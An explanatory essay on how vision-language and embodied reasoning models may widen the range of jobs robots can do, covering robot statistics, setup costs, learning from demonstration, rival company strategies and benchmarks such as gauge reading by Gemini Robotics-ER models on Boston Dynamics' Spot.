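# Visual reasoning in robots and the range of work they can usefully do

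## What robots do today and why new uses arrive slowly

A robot is a machine that moves, or moves other things, under the control of a program and with some independence from a human operator. Robots have worked in factories since the 1960s, where they weld car bodies, load presses and stack boxes on pallets. Elsewhere they mostly carry goods across warehouses and clean floors. These jobs are a small part of the physical work that people do. The list has grown slowly, and each addition has taken a lot of work. Over the past few years AI companies have built large models that can interpret images and reason about them, and many roboticists now argue that these models will let robots do jobs that nobody found worth automating one at a time.

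### Robot types and numbers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or similar devices. ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled arm for industrial automation that moves in at least three axes (directions in which it can slide or turn) and that its owner can reprogram and adapt to different jobs. A service robot is any robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment, which includes both hospital delivery carts and robot vacuum cleaners.

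Most robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. Its yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), counts a wheeled platform with an arm on top as two robots, with the platform under service robots and the arm under industrial robots. It does not count an arm that a person steers from a distance as an industrial robot, because ISO classifies it as a "robotic device". The federation also excludes self-driving cars, remote-controlled drones and software "bots", according to its slides for *World Robotics 2025* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025).

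*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics in September 2026, gives the newest figures for factories. About 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones during the year, 354,000 of them in China. Except for Japan, which reports its own figure, Müller estimates the number in use by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot is retired after exactly 12 years. A study from 2000 suggested that 15 years would be more accurate, while some of the cheap robots of recent years may last less than five.

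More than half of the robots that factories installed in 2023, nearly 300,000 of 541,302, went to handling jobs, according to HolonIQ's *Installations of industrial robots by application globally, 2023 (Thousands of Installations)* (2024), a chart of the federation's data. Handling means feeding parts to a machine and taking them out again, packing, and stacking pallets. The federation's other main classes are welding and soldering, dispensing (paint, glue, sealant), processing (cutting, grinding, polishing) and assembly. Three industries installed more than three-fifths of the world's new robots in 2024. Electronics makers installed 128,899, the car industry 126,088, and metal and machinery firms 88,777. The food industry installed 20,792.

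Sales of professional service robots are smaller than those of factory robots, and the figures are less certain. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, according to the federation's release, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, moving materials around warehouses and plants or making deliveries. Hospitality robots came second, and most of them guide visitors, give information or put a distant person on a screen. Cleaning robots, mainly floor cleaners, came third. Surgical robots, counted in a separate medical category, added 8,400 units, and full-size humanoids about 7,000. Households bought some 34 million consumer robots, largely simple domestic machines.

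These service figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. A year earlier, it knew of 944 manufacturers and had data from 293. The true totals are therefore higher by an unknown amount. The federation also warns against comparing one year's report with another's.

### One bracket, from a tray and from a bin

Most of this work shares a feature that a count of machines does not show. In one example, a robot has to pick up a steel bracket about the size of a hand and place it in a press.

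In the easy version, the brackets sit in a tray whose pockets hold each one the same way up, and a frame bolted to the table keeps every tray in the same spot. An engineer steers the gripper at the end of the arm, often just two fingers or a suction cup, to the first pocket and stores that position. The program is then a list of movements: go above the pocket, descend, close the gripper, lift, carry, release, shift by one pocket's width and start again. The robot needs no camera and can repeat the cycle all day at high speed, but it fails if someone knocks the frame a centimetre out of place. If a pocket is empty, the gripper closes on nothing, unless the engineer has added a sensor to detect this.

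Now the same brackets arrive loose in a bin, mixed with two other kinds of part. No stored position is any use. A camera, usually one that measures depth as well as colour, takes a picture of the bin, and software has to do the following before the arm moves at all:

- find one bracket among the overlapping shapes;
- work out where it lies and how it is tilted, which takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation;
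- choose a place to grip that no neighbouring part or bin wall obstructs;
- convert all of this from the camera's coordinates into the arm's, where an error of a few millimetres can mean a miss.

Then problems come up that no one listed at the start. Shiny steel reflects light and leaves holes in the depth image. Two brackets hook together and come up as a pair. A bracket hangs from the gripper at an arbitrary angle, so the robot has to turn it before it will fit the press. The last bracket lies flat in a corner where the fingers cannot reach it.

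The tray is a controlled setting, with known parts in known positions. In an open setting, the robot cannot count on either. Most real places fall between the two. A conveyor belt that carries one flat part at a time under a camera is only slightly open, the mixed bin is more open, and a stranger's kitchen is far more open still. Even the transport robots that lead the service statistics often work in fairly controlled settings, and the federation's 2025 slides list indoor areas without public traffic as a separate field.

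In a controlled setting, people have done the seeing and sorting in advance, or have paid for another machine to do it. If a robot picks brackets from a tray, for example, somebody had to put them there. A car plant that makes the same model for years can afford this preparation, but a workshop that makes forty brackets on Tuesday and something else on Wednesday cannot.

### A new project for every task

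By definition, an industrial robot must be reprogrammable and multipurpose. Müller explains that reprogrammable means its movements can be changed without physically altering the robot, while multipurpose means it can be adapted to a different application by physically altering it. The definition also doesn't count the gripper as part of the arm. A factory therefore buys an arm from a robot maker that can do many tasks, but only after someone equips it for each one.

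Setting up a robot for a new task is often the job of a system integrator, a firm that buys robots and other equipment and combines them into a working installation. If the task is feeding brackets to a press, the integrator would choose or design gripper fingers, build a tray or install a camera and lighting, write the program, decide what happens when a pick fails, connect the robot to the press, make the installation safe for people nearby, and test it. Switching from the bracket to a hose means redoing much of this work, because a hose bends and the fingers, vision software and error handling were all designed for a rigid part. The one-time cost of this work is called the setup cost, and a short production run spreads it over few parts.

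The federation has seen the effect in its own market. Müller writes that the share of companies that use robots is "still rather small", and that the engineering robots require, including vision and process design, often keeps smaller firms from adopting them. The integrators who supply those skills are "quite often the bottleneck". But many suppliers now let users program an arm by guiding it by hand, or offer libraries of ready-made programs, which may make an integrator unnecessary for a simple task in a simple setting.

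A more basic reason the work does not carry over from task to task is that a task program contains only what its author foresaw, and in an open setting nobody can foresee enough. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with a rowboat. To cross a river in the boat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however long you make the list, someone can always add another condition. A bolted-down tray solves the problem by removing most of the things that could go wrong, so the remaining list is short enough to write down.

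### Programs that learn from examples

The alternative is to have the program learn from examples. A policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. It is usually a neural network, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts. At each moment *t* the policy π takes an observation *o* (camera images, the angles of the joints) and produces an action *a*, such as a small displacement of the gripper:

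*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ)

The controller carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop runs again, typically many times a second.

The most common way to train such a policy to handle objects is learning from demonstration. A person does the task with the robot, often by teleoperation (remote operation), in which the operator moves a pair of hand controllers or a small copy of the arm and the robot follows. A computer records each observation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts the policy's weights until its action for each recorded observation is close to the person's. Nobody has to write down what a graspable bracket looks like. If the demonstrations include tilted and half-hidden brackets, the policy can learn to deal with those.

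A policy trained on demonstrations can also drift. An error may leave the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever put it, with a camera view unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's output is then close to guesswork. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erring at each step of a hundred-step task. If it recovers immediately from every error, it will average 0.1 bad steps per attempt. If it never recovers, it will average about five, or about 50 times as many. People who collect demonstrations therefore often include recoveries from mistakes on purpose.

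Learning from demonstration replaces much of the programming, but a person still has to give new demonstrations for each new task. People can do this by operating the robot remotely, and they can also take over remotely when a robot gets stuck at work. A viewer therefore can't learn much from a video of a robot clearing a table without knowing whether a person was steering it.

A multimodal model is a large AI model that can reason about images or video as well as text. It learns from enormous collections of pictures and writing, most of which have nothing to do with robots. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are small units of data. A text token is a word or part of one, and an image token typically represents a small patch of the picture. The model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more time and can delay a robot arm's next command. Movements can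 be written as tokens too, which is one way to build a vision-language-action model, a policy made by training a multimodal model further on robot data.

These models are interesting for bin picking because they can work without training examples from the factory, which roboticists call zero-shot performance. Given a photograph of the bin, a good one can point out the topmost bracket or detect that a cable tie holds two brackets together. This does not necessarily help the robot close its fingers in the right place.

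### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar remarks in the same decade, and the observation is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how, whereas formal reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point in 1966, that people know more than they can tell. Engineers therefore can't get the rules for picking up a wet glass by asking people how they do it.

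This explains the history above fairly well. When robots depended on written rules, they succeeded at tasks whose rules were short. It is also a reason not to judge how well a model will do physical tasks from its exam results, since machines have been good at one and poor at the other before.

Moravec's paradox, the 1980s observation that machines often struggle with skills people find effortless, explains less than people sometimes expect. Part of it is already out of date, since recognising faces was a standard example of such a skill and trained networks now do it well. One plausible reason is that billions of pictures exist, whereas hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it opens a jar. If that is right, how hard a skill is for a machine depends at least as much on the supply of examples as on how long ago it evolved, and sight could become easy for robots long before touch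 does. The paradox also doesn't distinguish the physical tasks that robots do well from those they do badly. A factory arm lays down its thousandth weld in the same place as its first, which no adult can do. Nor does the paradox account for cost. A robot may be able to fold napkins and still cost more than the folding is worth.

The federation expects better AI, machine vision and easier programming to open automation to new applications and customers. It represents the companies that sell the robots, and its September release gives no estimate of how large the effect will be.

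If a model can interpret and reason about any scene a camera shows it, without an engineer preparing it for each one, would more jobs be worth giving to a robot?

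## The argument for many new robot uses, premise by premise

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains general-purpose models for controlling robots, thinks such models would make many more jobs worth giving to a robot. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) argues this by comparing robotics with software. A developer with an idea for an app that handles language can use a model that another company has already trained. Anyone with an idea for a robot still has to write the control software, gather the data and train the models before finding out whether the idea was any good. A ready-made "physical intelligence layer" would supply those parts, and the company hopes this will cut the cost of exploring new uses. Elsewhere on its website, the company promises a "Cambrian explosion of robotics applications".

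Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company and a professor at UC Berkeley, told the podcast TWIML AI that every new robot application now takes an entire company or research lab. On another podcast, Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), he said he would like anybody to be able to build a new machine or pick a new job, load the model, get "a respectable first attempt" and improve it from there. He compared this with personal computers, which people put into cars and refrigerators once general-purpose operating systems existed. He thinks the most interesting robots may likewise be ones that few people now imagine.

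Google DeepMind also wants to supply an "intelligence layer" for robots of every shape. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that skills learned on one robot body are very hard to move to another. One of the company's new models can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. That would lower the cost of switching to a different robot, but Levine's complaint is mostly about the cost of switching to a different job.

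Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Software holds robots back more than hardware does.
2. A model that can see and reason in general removes much of the engineering that each new task now requires.
3. That competence carries over into movement.
4. The resulting robot is reliable enough and cheap enough to pay for itself.
5. When it becomes cheap to try a robot on something new, people find uses that nobody planned.

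The first four premises would be enough to expect some new uses. The claim that there will be many, in unexpected places, depends on the fifth.

Some companies reach the same conclusion without premise 3. Generalist, a rival of Physical Intelligence, trains its models from scratch on data from wearable devices. According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Generalist believes that once a company has enough good robot data, ideas inherited from a vision-language model may be wrong and get in the way. On that view, the model would instead learn about movement directly.

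### Three ways the range of work could widen

"New use" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A robot may cope with more variation within a job it already does. Warehouse picking robots have long struggled with two-piece shoeboxes because the lid falls off when the robot lifts the box. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* that Nomagic, a Warsaw company that makes picking robots, won an industry award in 2026 for a machine that can handle these boxes.

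A robot may also do the same job at more sites. Ultra, one of Physical Intelligence's partners, puts robots at existing packing stations in warehouses across the US to pack online orders. Each warehouse has its own workflow, goods and packaging machines, so each new site may incur part of the setup cost again.

Finally, a robot may do a job that no robot did before. Weave, another partner, has robots folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, including shorts and long-sleeved shirts of very different sizes and fabrics. People have built folding machines and laboratory demonstrations before, so whether this job is entirely new depends on how narrowly one defines it. Order packing by Ultra's robots is also hard to classify. Ultra describes the task as historically impossible to automate, so packing in its first warehouse would be a new job, but each later warehouse would only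 add a site for the same job.

Handling shoeboxes and working in additional warehouses could account for more robots than all the novel jobs combined. They would barely show up in robot statistics as new uses, because both fall under handling, an existing category. Most people who hear that robots will find many new uses probably picture novel jobs, such as work in laundromats.

### Does software hold robots back more than hardware?

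Karol Hausman, another founder of Physical Intelligence, argues for premise 1 in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He says that more than a decade ago, robots could clean an entire house if a person operated them remotely, so their motors and grippers were good enough, but they lacked the intelligence to work without the operator. When an interviewer suggested that jobs such as peeling and dicing an onion might have had to wait for better hands, Hausman replied that even robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables before now.

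Levine adds that current AI does not push robot hardware to its limits. In an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), he said he worked in 2014 with a research robot that cost $400,000, though that was a complete wheeled robot with two arms. The single arms he later bought for his Berkeley lab cost $30,000 each, and those at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000. Levine attributes part of the drop in price to software. An arm that repeats stored movements, like the one emptying a tray of brackets, has to be very precise. An arm guided by cameras can correct its errors, so it can be cheaper and less precise.

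Remote operation is a good but limited test of what a machine can do. When a skilled and patient operator completes a job remotely, that proves the hardware is capable of it, but not that the machine can work at a human pace or that its fingers will last a year. It also provides no evidence that the machine can do jobs that remote operators can't.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that hands and touch are a large part of the problem. Brooks's companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investors' money with the humanoid companies he criticises.

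The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant robot hand. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, nobody has made one strong, robust and long-lived enough for industrial work.

Human hands also have a sensitive sense of touch, with about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in their hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

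The most important part of Brooks's objection for AI is about data. Training on huge data sets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, but Brooks points out that people already knew how to record these signals so that others could understand them elsewhere or later. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a voice to keep, cameras preserved what the eye needs, and writing had existed for millennia. Nobody has an equivalent technology for capturing, storing and replaying touch. Several humanoid companies are training their robots on videos of human hands, which Brooks thinks is the wrong data. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

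The match experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. Losing some of her sense of touch made the woman much slower, which would matter to anyone paying for the work, but she still lit the match using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. She had presumably had little practice at working that way.

Both sides agree that good feedback can make up for imprecise movement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes the human body as an imprecise machine that does precise work because it has so many sensors. Levine says much the same about cheap arms and cameras. The two sides disagree about whether a camera can provide enough of the feedback that a fingertip does.

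Brooks's essay recommended a list of household challenges by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company, who had picked tasks he thought would defeat existing methods. Holson expected that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force feedback, and that handling a key or turning a sock inside out would need a hand with many fingers. Three months later Physical Intelligence tried the list with two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson as saying he had been wrong on all those counts.

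Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes giving a little further training on each challenge to π0.6, a vision-language-action model the company had already trained on many robot tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. An ordinary vision-language model with the same extra training but no earlier robot training never completed any of the tasks.

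A robot without touch can use vision to judge force when it spreads peanut butter, Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, which puts the company's tally at 11 of 15 challenges. A wrist camera very close to the fingers shows the rubber fingertips bending, the knife deflecting and the bread squashing, and the model can infer the force from those. Holson says he had "wildly underestimated" vision and simple grippers. He still considers it an open question whether cameras are enough, and notes that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras.

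Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the same company, told Sequoia's podcast that a coffee-making robot there pressed the ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. The robot lacked suitable examples of how hard to press, because the people who demonstrated the job had only been making sure that the grounds were flat. After 30 to 50 attempts with human corrections, it pressed much more gently.

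Hardware did limit the robot in two of Holson's hardest challenges. The gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. No amount of training would have fixed either problem. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a five-fingered hand that ties knots and seals ziplock bags, so better hands may become useful as the models improve, although a demonstration can't show how long such a hand would last in a factory. Nomagic, which makes its money from warehouse robots, writes in *Solving edge cases is solving robotics* that "the smartest model still needs a gripper that can deliver," and it designs its own grippers and tool changers.

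Premise 1 therefore holds for jobs that a person could do by remote control with a simple gripper, and there are more of these than Holson expected. It fails for jobs like the sleeve. We can't learn much about the remaining cases from the 52% success rate, because a failure might be due to the model or to the lack of touch. Having a practised person operate the robot remotely, seeing only its camera images, could separate the two causes. If the operator succeeds nearly every time, the failures are due to the model. If the operator fails about as often as the model on many tasks that customers want, premise 1 is wrong.

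### Generality first or mastery first

People who agree that software is the bottleneck still disagree about how to build it. According to Invest Like the Best's *Sergey Levine* (2026), Levine thinks a system that learns across many robots, places and tasks may scale better than a collection of specialised systems. The reasoning is that a model trained on varied work learns reusable physical regularities, such as how cloth hangs or how a box tips over, so each new task needs little data of its own. Physical Intelligence points to language models, which replaced specialised language software on the tasks that software was built for.

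An experiment also helped persuade Levine to start the company. About a year earlier, he and colleagues asked 33 other robotics labs for their data, trained one model on all of it and sent the model to a few of the labs for testing. Each lab compared it with the system it had developed for its own robot and task, such as routing cables or putting objects into drawers. The shared model's success rate was 50% better on average, which surprised Levine because researchers tune their own systems heavily.

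The result shows that training on pooled data can work better than training on a single lab's data. Levine himself says the tasks were academic ones that would look unimpressive on video. The experiment also didn't include a company that has recorded millions of attempts at one job, which is a much stronger specialist than a university lab.

Levine's other evidence is behaviour that nobody deliberately taught. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally took two T-shirts from a bin, started folding one, found the other in the way and threw it back. It did the same with other objects that people dropped on the table. He thinks the model is combining behaviours from its training in new ways, and that this will become more common as the data grows more diverse.

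Most venture money has gone to the generalists, according to the newsletter Not Boring, which is evidence of what investors hope for. Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* (2024) judges that an earlier group of robot-learning companies, Covariant, Ambi and Dexterity, started too soon to profit from a similar vision.

Nomagic is taking the opposite approach. Its chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, previously a core member of DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, calls the usual strategy generality-first and his own mastery-first. A mastery-first company chooses a real job, deploys robots to do it, works through the rare failures until the system is dependable, and then expands to neighbouring jobs. Wulfmeier argues in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that the last stretch of reliability, up to 99.9% and beyond, comes from deployment and cannot come from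 pretraining. Rare problems show up only in production, so nobody can put them all into a training set in advance.

He told Kahn that simulation and remote-controlled demonstrations can get a model to about 80% on a fairly wide range of tasks, and that 80% is basically useless in a warehouse. A robot that needs a person's help even once an hour is often uneconomical. Nomagic therefore uses older, conventional robot software to catch its model's mistakes, and trains the model on data from robots already at work, which make two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone. The company reports that a first model deployed this way roughly halved how often its robots needed human intervention.

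The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Wulfmeier says that generalist models are capable and improving quickly, and Nomagic builds on them. Physical Intelligence improves its models by having them practise individual jobs, and Levine told Patel that a narrower job lets a robot get into the real world sooner. The strategies also suit what each company owns. Nomagic has a fleet of working robots whose data its rivals can't easily obtain, and a model that anyone can load would reduce that advantage.

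An interviewer asked Springenberg whether learning to press coffee better made the robot better at folding boxes. "In this specific case, no," he said. The method carries over from one job to the next, but the improvement does not yet, though he expects some transfer between similar motions as the models grow. If improvements stay this narrow, Nomagic will have trouble using its mastery of one job to expand into others, and each of Physical Intelligence's customers will have to pay for the final gains in reliability on its own tasks.

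The choice of strategy affects how robots' range of work first widens. Under mastery-first, robots would handle more variation in existing warehouse jobs, then spread to neighbouring tasks and sites, and reach homes much later. Wulfmeier predicts that the first real proof will come from an established company's robots rather than from a novel application. Under generality-first, a small business could try an odd job straight away if it could accept a mediocre first attempt. Settling the dispute would require giving both kinds of system the same unfamiliar job and counting the hours of data and engineering each needs to reach the reliability a customer demands.

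### What would refute the other premises

Premise 2 would fail if preparing a robot for its tenth task with a general model took about as much work as conventional engineering. The work might only shift from writing programs to collecting demonstrations. Early outside experience is encouraging but limited. Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* reports that Physical Intelligence's open model was refreshingly easy to set up, but the version tested had already received extra training for the lab's arm and camera arrangement. A workshop that tried the model on an unusual machine would learn more about whether the premise holds.

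The comparison with apps has a related weakness. A language app is all software, so a ready-made model can supply most of its difficult parts. A robot also needs grippers, fixtures and safety work, and if these make up most of its setup cost, even a perfect model would leave most of that cost in place.

Premise 3 would be weakened if models that reason much better about images made the same robot no better at moving, given the same robot training. The whole argument could still hold if Generalist is right that movement data alone is enough.

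Premise 4 is the easiest to check because customers keep financial records. It would fail if, after several generations of models, robots in ordinary paid work still needed so much help that the helpers and machines cost more than the workers they replaced. It would also fail if robots were profitable at a few sites but lost money everywhere that the goods or the layout changed often, since those are the places where the argument implies robots will find new uses.

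Premise 5 is harder to test, because its defenders can always say that the surprising uses are still to come. Hausman offers some early support. After Physical Intelligence released its models openly, people applied them to more things than he had imagined, including driving, surgical robots and agriculture. But he doesn't say that any of these became a working product, and people were building self-driving cars and surgical robots long before. A fair test would be possible once outsiders can try a robot on a new job for little money. If thousands of them do so over several years, and nearly all the robots that stay in service are doing jobs already on today's lists, premise 5 is false.

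## Seeing, visual reasoning and embodied reasoning

According to Premise 2, a model with a general ability to see and reason removes much of the engineering behind each new robot task. "See and reason" is too broad to test. A robot that works alone has to recognise objects, locate them precisely, work out what the scene implies, and judge whether its last action worked. A model can be very good at one of these and poor at another.

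### Four abilities and one shelf

Suppose a robot has to fetch a jar of mustard from a cluttered kitchen shelf. The jar stands behind a cereal box, and a bottle of vinegar leans against it.

Recognition means naming what is there, such as identifying the jar as mustard and not curry powder from a strip of yellow label beside the box. Location means saying where the jar is accurately enough to act on, for example by giving the image coordinates of a point on the lid where the gripper could close. Inference means working out what the picture doesn't show directly, such as that the robot has to move the cereal box first and that the vinegar will fall if the jar comes out. Success judgement means telling from a new picture, after the gripper has closed and pulled back, whether the jar came with it or slipped back behind the box.

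Visual reasoning is drawing conclusions from images beyond naming what is in them. Roboticists call it embodied reasoning when those conclusions guide a physical action, such as where to grip or what to do next. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's robot models of that name, also counts pointing at objects and matching the same spot in two camera views as embodied reasoning. The report came with a public test called ERQA.

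A robot often needs several of these abilities for a single action. *ABot-ER* (2026), a report on another embodied reasoning model, describes a demonstration in which a person sits across a table from a robot and lays out 6 + 9 in blocks marked with dots. The robot has to add two blocks showing the answer, 15. It must count the dots, account for the sum appearing right to left in its camera image, place the tens digit before the ones digit, find a free spot and a place to grip, and check whether the last block reached the table or fell on the way. These judgments must also be consistent with each other. For example, the robot can't use a spot it has chosen for a block if something is already standing there.

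Tests show that a model can be much better at one of these abilities than another. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the FlagEval team at the research institute BAAI asked 18 models to read images of measuring instruments. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right number for only 30.7%. A model can get the unit by recognising the instrument or reading a printed label, but to get the number it has to judge exactly where a needle lies between two marks. One model answered "10:10", the time that clocks in advertisements usually show, for 73% of the clocks.

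Newer models have gaps elsewhere. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 test cases. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered 68.9% of questions about spatial relations correctly, and OpenAI's Astra 69.4%. But on household, navigation and science tasks that take a series of actions, Qwen-Max completed 36.9% and Astra 80.3%. Some models marked roughly the right part of an object to hold but then chose a contact point that missed it. Others stopped before meeting the goal, for instance after walking up to a seat and giving the command to sit without ending up seated.

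### Reading a pressure gauge

Reading a gauge takes recognition, location and a little inference, and the answer is a number that anyone can check. DeepMind added gauge reading to its robot models in April 2026 with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, explain that the model can write and run small programs while it looks, so it doesn't have to answer at a glance. DeepMind calls this agentic vision.

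Suppose a robot has photographed a gauge that runs from 0 to 10 bar over three-quarters of a circle.

1. The model zooms in on the dial, so that the needle and the fine marks take up more of the image it works from.
2. It points, giving image coordinates for the needle and for marks on either side of it, say those for 4 and 6 bar.
3. A program turns the points into proportions. If the 4-bar mark lies 108° clockwise from zero, the 6-bar mark 162° and the needle 126°, the needle has covered a third of the gap.
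4. The model uses general knowledge to interpret the result, for example which unit the dial uses, or whether a second needle stands for the next decimal place. This is also the moment to reject an impossible answer, such as a pressure beyond the end of the scale.

With these illustrative angles, the third step is

reading = 4 + (126 − 108) / (162 − 108) × (6 − 4) ≈ 4.67 bar

A one-degree error in the needle's angle changes the reading by about 0.04 bar. If the needle is only 25 pixels long in the photograph, misplacing its tip by one pixel changes the measured angle by more than two degrees, so it helps to zoom in before measuring.

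ER 1.5, the previous version, read 23% of instruments correctly on DeepMind's own test. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, read 67%. ER 1.6 read 86% without agentic vision and 93% with it. Agentic vision halved the error rate from 14% to 7%, but most of the progress since ER 1.5 came from the model itself. DeepMind reports one combined figure for zooming and calculating, so it is unclear which helped more.

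The FlagEval team had found that letting models reason for longer in words barely improved their readings and sometimes made them worse. That fits with the success of agentic vision, because a closer look and a measurement add information about where the needle is that more words don't. The two tests used different images and models, though, so the scores of about 30% and 93% aren't directly comparable.

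All of this concerns gauges with constant readings. For *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) used a laboratory testing machine to move three kinds of instrument at steady speeds, and gave the videos to two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 3 models. To pass, a model's readings had to stay within 5% of the scale on average and follow the true movement closely. The only passes were by GPT-5.4, in two configurations with a linear depth gauge. In one example, all four models read the starting value correctly, but three then failed to track the needle. Some repeated the same number while the needle moved, and others gave values that changed in steps, as if they were looking at a few snapshots. The study did not test ER 1.6 or any newer model, but the problem matters for inspection because a single photograph can't show whether a pressure is swinging.

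### Inspection with Spot

Industrial inspection is a clean test of the case for new robot uses because the task is mostly visual. When a robot fails to peel an orange, the cause could be its vision, planning, fingers or lack of touch. An inspection robot only has to walk to a gauge and photograph it. Spot, the four-legged robot made by the US company Boston Dynamics, could already do that, so premise 3, about movement, hardly matters here. Inspection mainly tests premise 2, that a general model can replace the vision software engineers would otherwise adapt to each site. Fu and colleagues describe that software as heavily customised for one environment and liable to struggle in others.

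Inspection also provides a little evidence for premise 5. Graesser and Xu write that DeepMind discovered instrument reading as a use through its work with Boston Dynamics, so the idea came from a company with customers in factories. However, Spot was already doing inspection rounds, so the model expanded what it could check on them rather than giving robots a new job.

Boston Dynamics put ER 1.6 into AIVI-Learning, the visual inspection tool in Orbit, which is the company's software for managing Spots and their data. Existing AIVI-Learning customers got the new model on 8 April 2026, six days before DeepMind announced it. The tool can now read analogue gauges, estimate the liquid level in a tank or pipe from its sight glass (a viewing window), count pallets, detect puddles and check whether a work area is in order. Customers can see the reasoning behind each answer.

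Data sharing has replaced part of the setup work. Customers must share data from their sites, which Boston Dynamics uses to train its models. The company also updates the models in the cloud, so a customer's accuracy can improve without any work on site. A plant manager might still want to retest the tool after each update, since a model that is better on average can be worse on a particular gauge.

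At the launch, Boston Dynamics promised better accuracy but gave no figures. The nearest guide is DeepMind's 93%, which comes from its own images rather than a customer's plant. If that rate carried over, a robot reading a hundred gauges on a round would get about seven wrong. Those errors may be acceptable if a person looks at the photograph behind each alarm and the software flags any reading that differs sharply from yesterday's. Reporting a dangerous pressure as normal would be much less acceptable, because nobody would look at the photograph.

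A Fast Company article listed on Boston Dynamics' website reports that the brewer AB InBev increased Spot's monitoring of a brewery fivefold in a year, and that Michelin's Spots led to 72 work orders. Both figures suggest that customers use the robots for real maintenance. Neither figure measures how often the robots were wrong, or how many of the 72 faults a person on a normal round would have caught.

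In a different project, two Spot engineers at Boston Dynamics, Issac Ross and Nikhil Devraj, had ER 1.5 direct the robot as it picked up shoes and soda cans in a house. They call the tidying "an experimental step" and contrast it with the inspection tool, which customers already have. Despite the model's general knowledge of objects such as shoes and shoe racks, the engineers had to tell it in writing that Spot's front cameras sit too low to be useful for raised surfaces.

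### Following a task on video

One of ER 1.6's weaker areas was judging when a task was finished. The news site The Information pointed out that, on Google's own benchmarks, the model had improved only incrementally at this with one camera. It improved more with several camera feeds, which many factory and warehouse robots have.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which DeepMind released in July 2026, takes continuous video instead of snapshots. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say this lets it notice a spill or a slip in the middle of a step. It still relies on a vision-language-action model, such as Gemini Robotics 2, to produce movements.

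Two of its new abilities concern time. In moment finding, the model identifies the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which the model returns the second at which a task was completed, or an empty answer if it never was. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy, an average distance of 0.96 seconds between the model's answer and the true moment, and four times the speed of much larger models with similar accuracy. A one-second delay matters little when a robot is checking that it has tied a rubbish bag, but a machine that fills a 250-millilitre cup in ten seconds would pour another 25 millilitres in that time.

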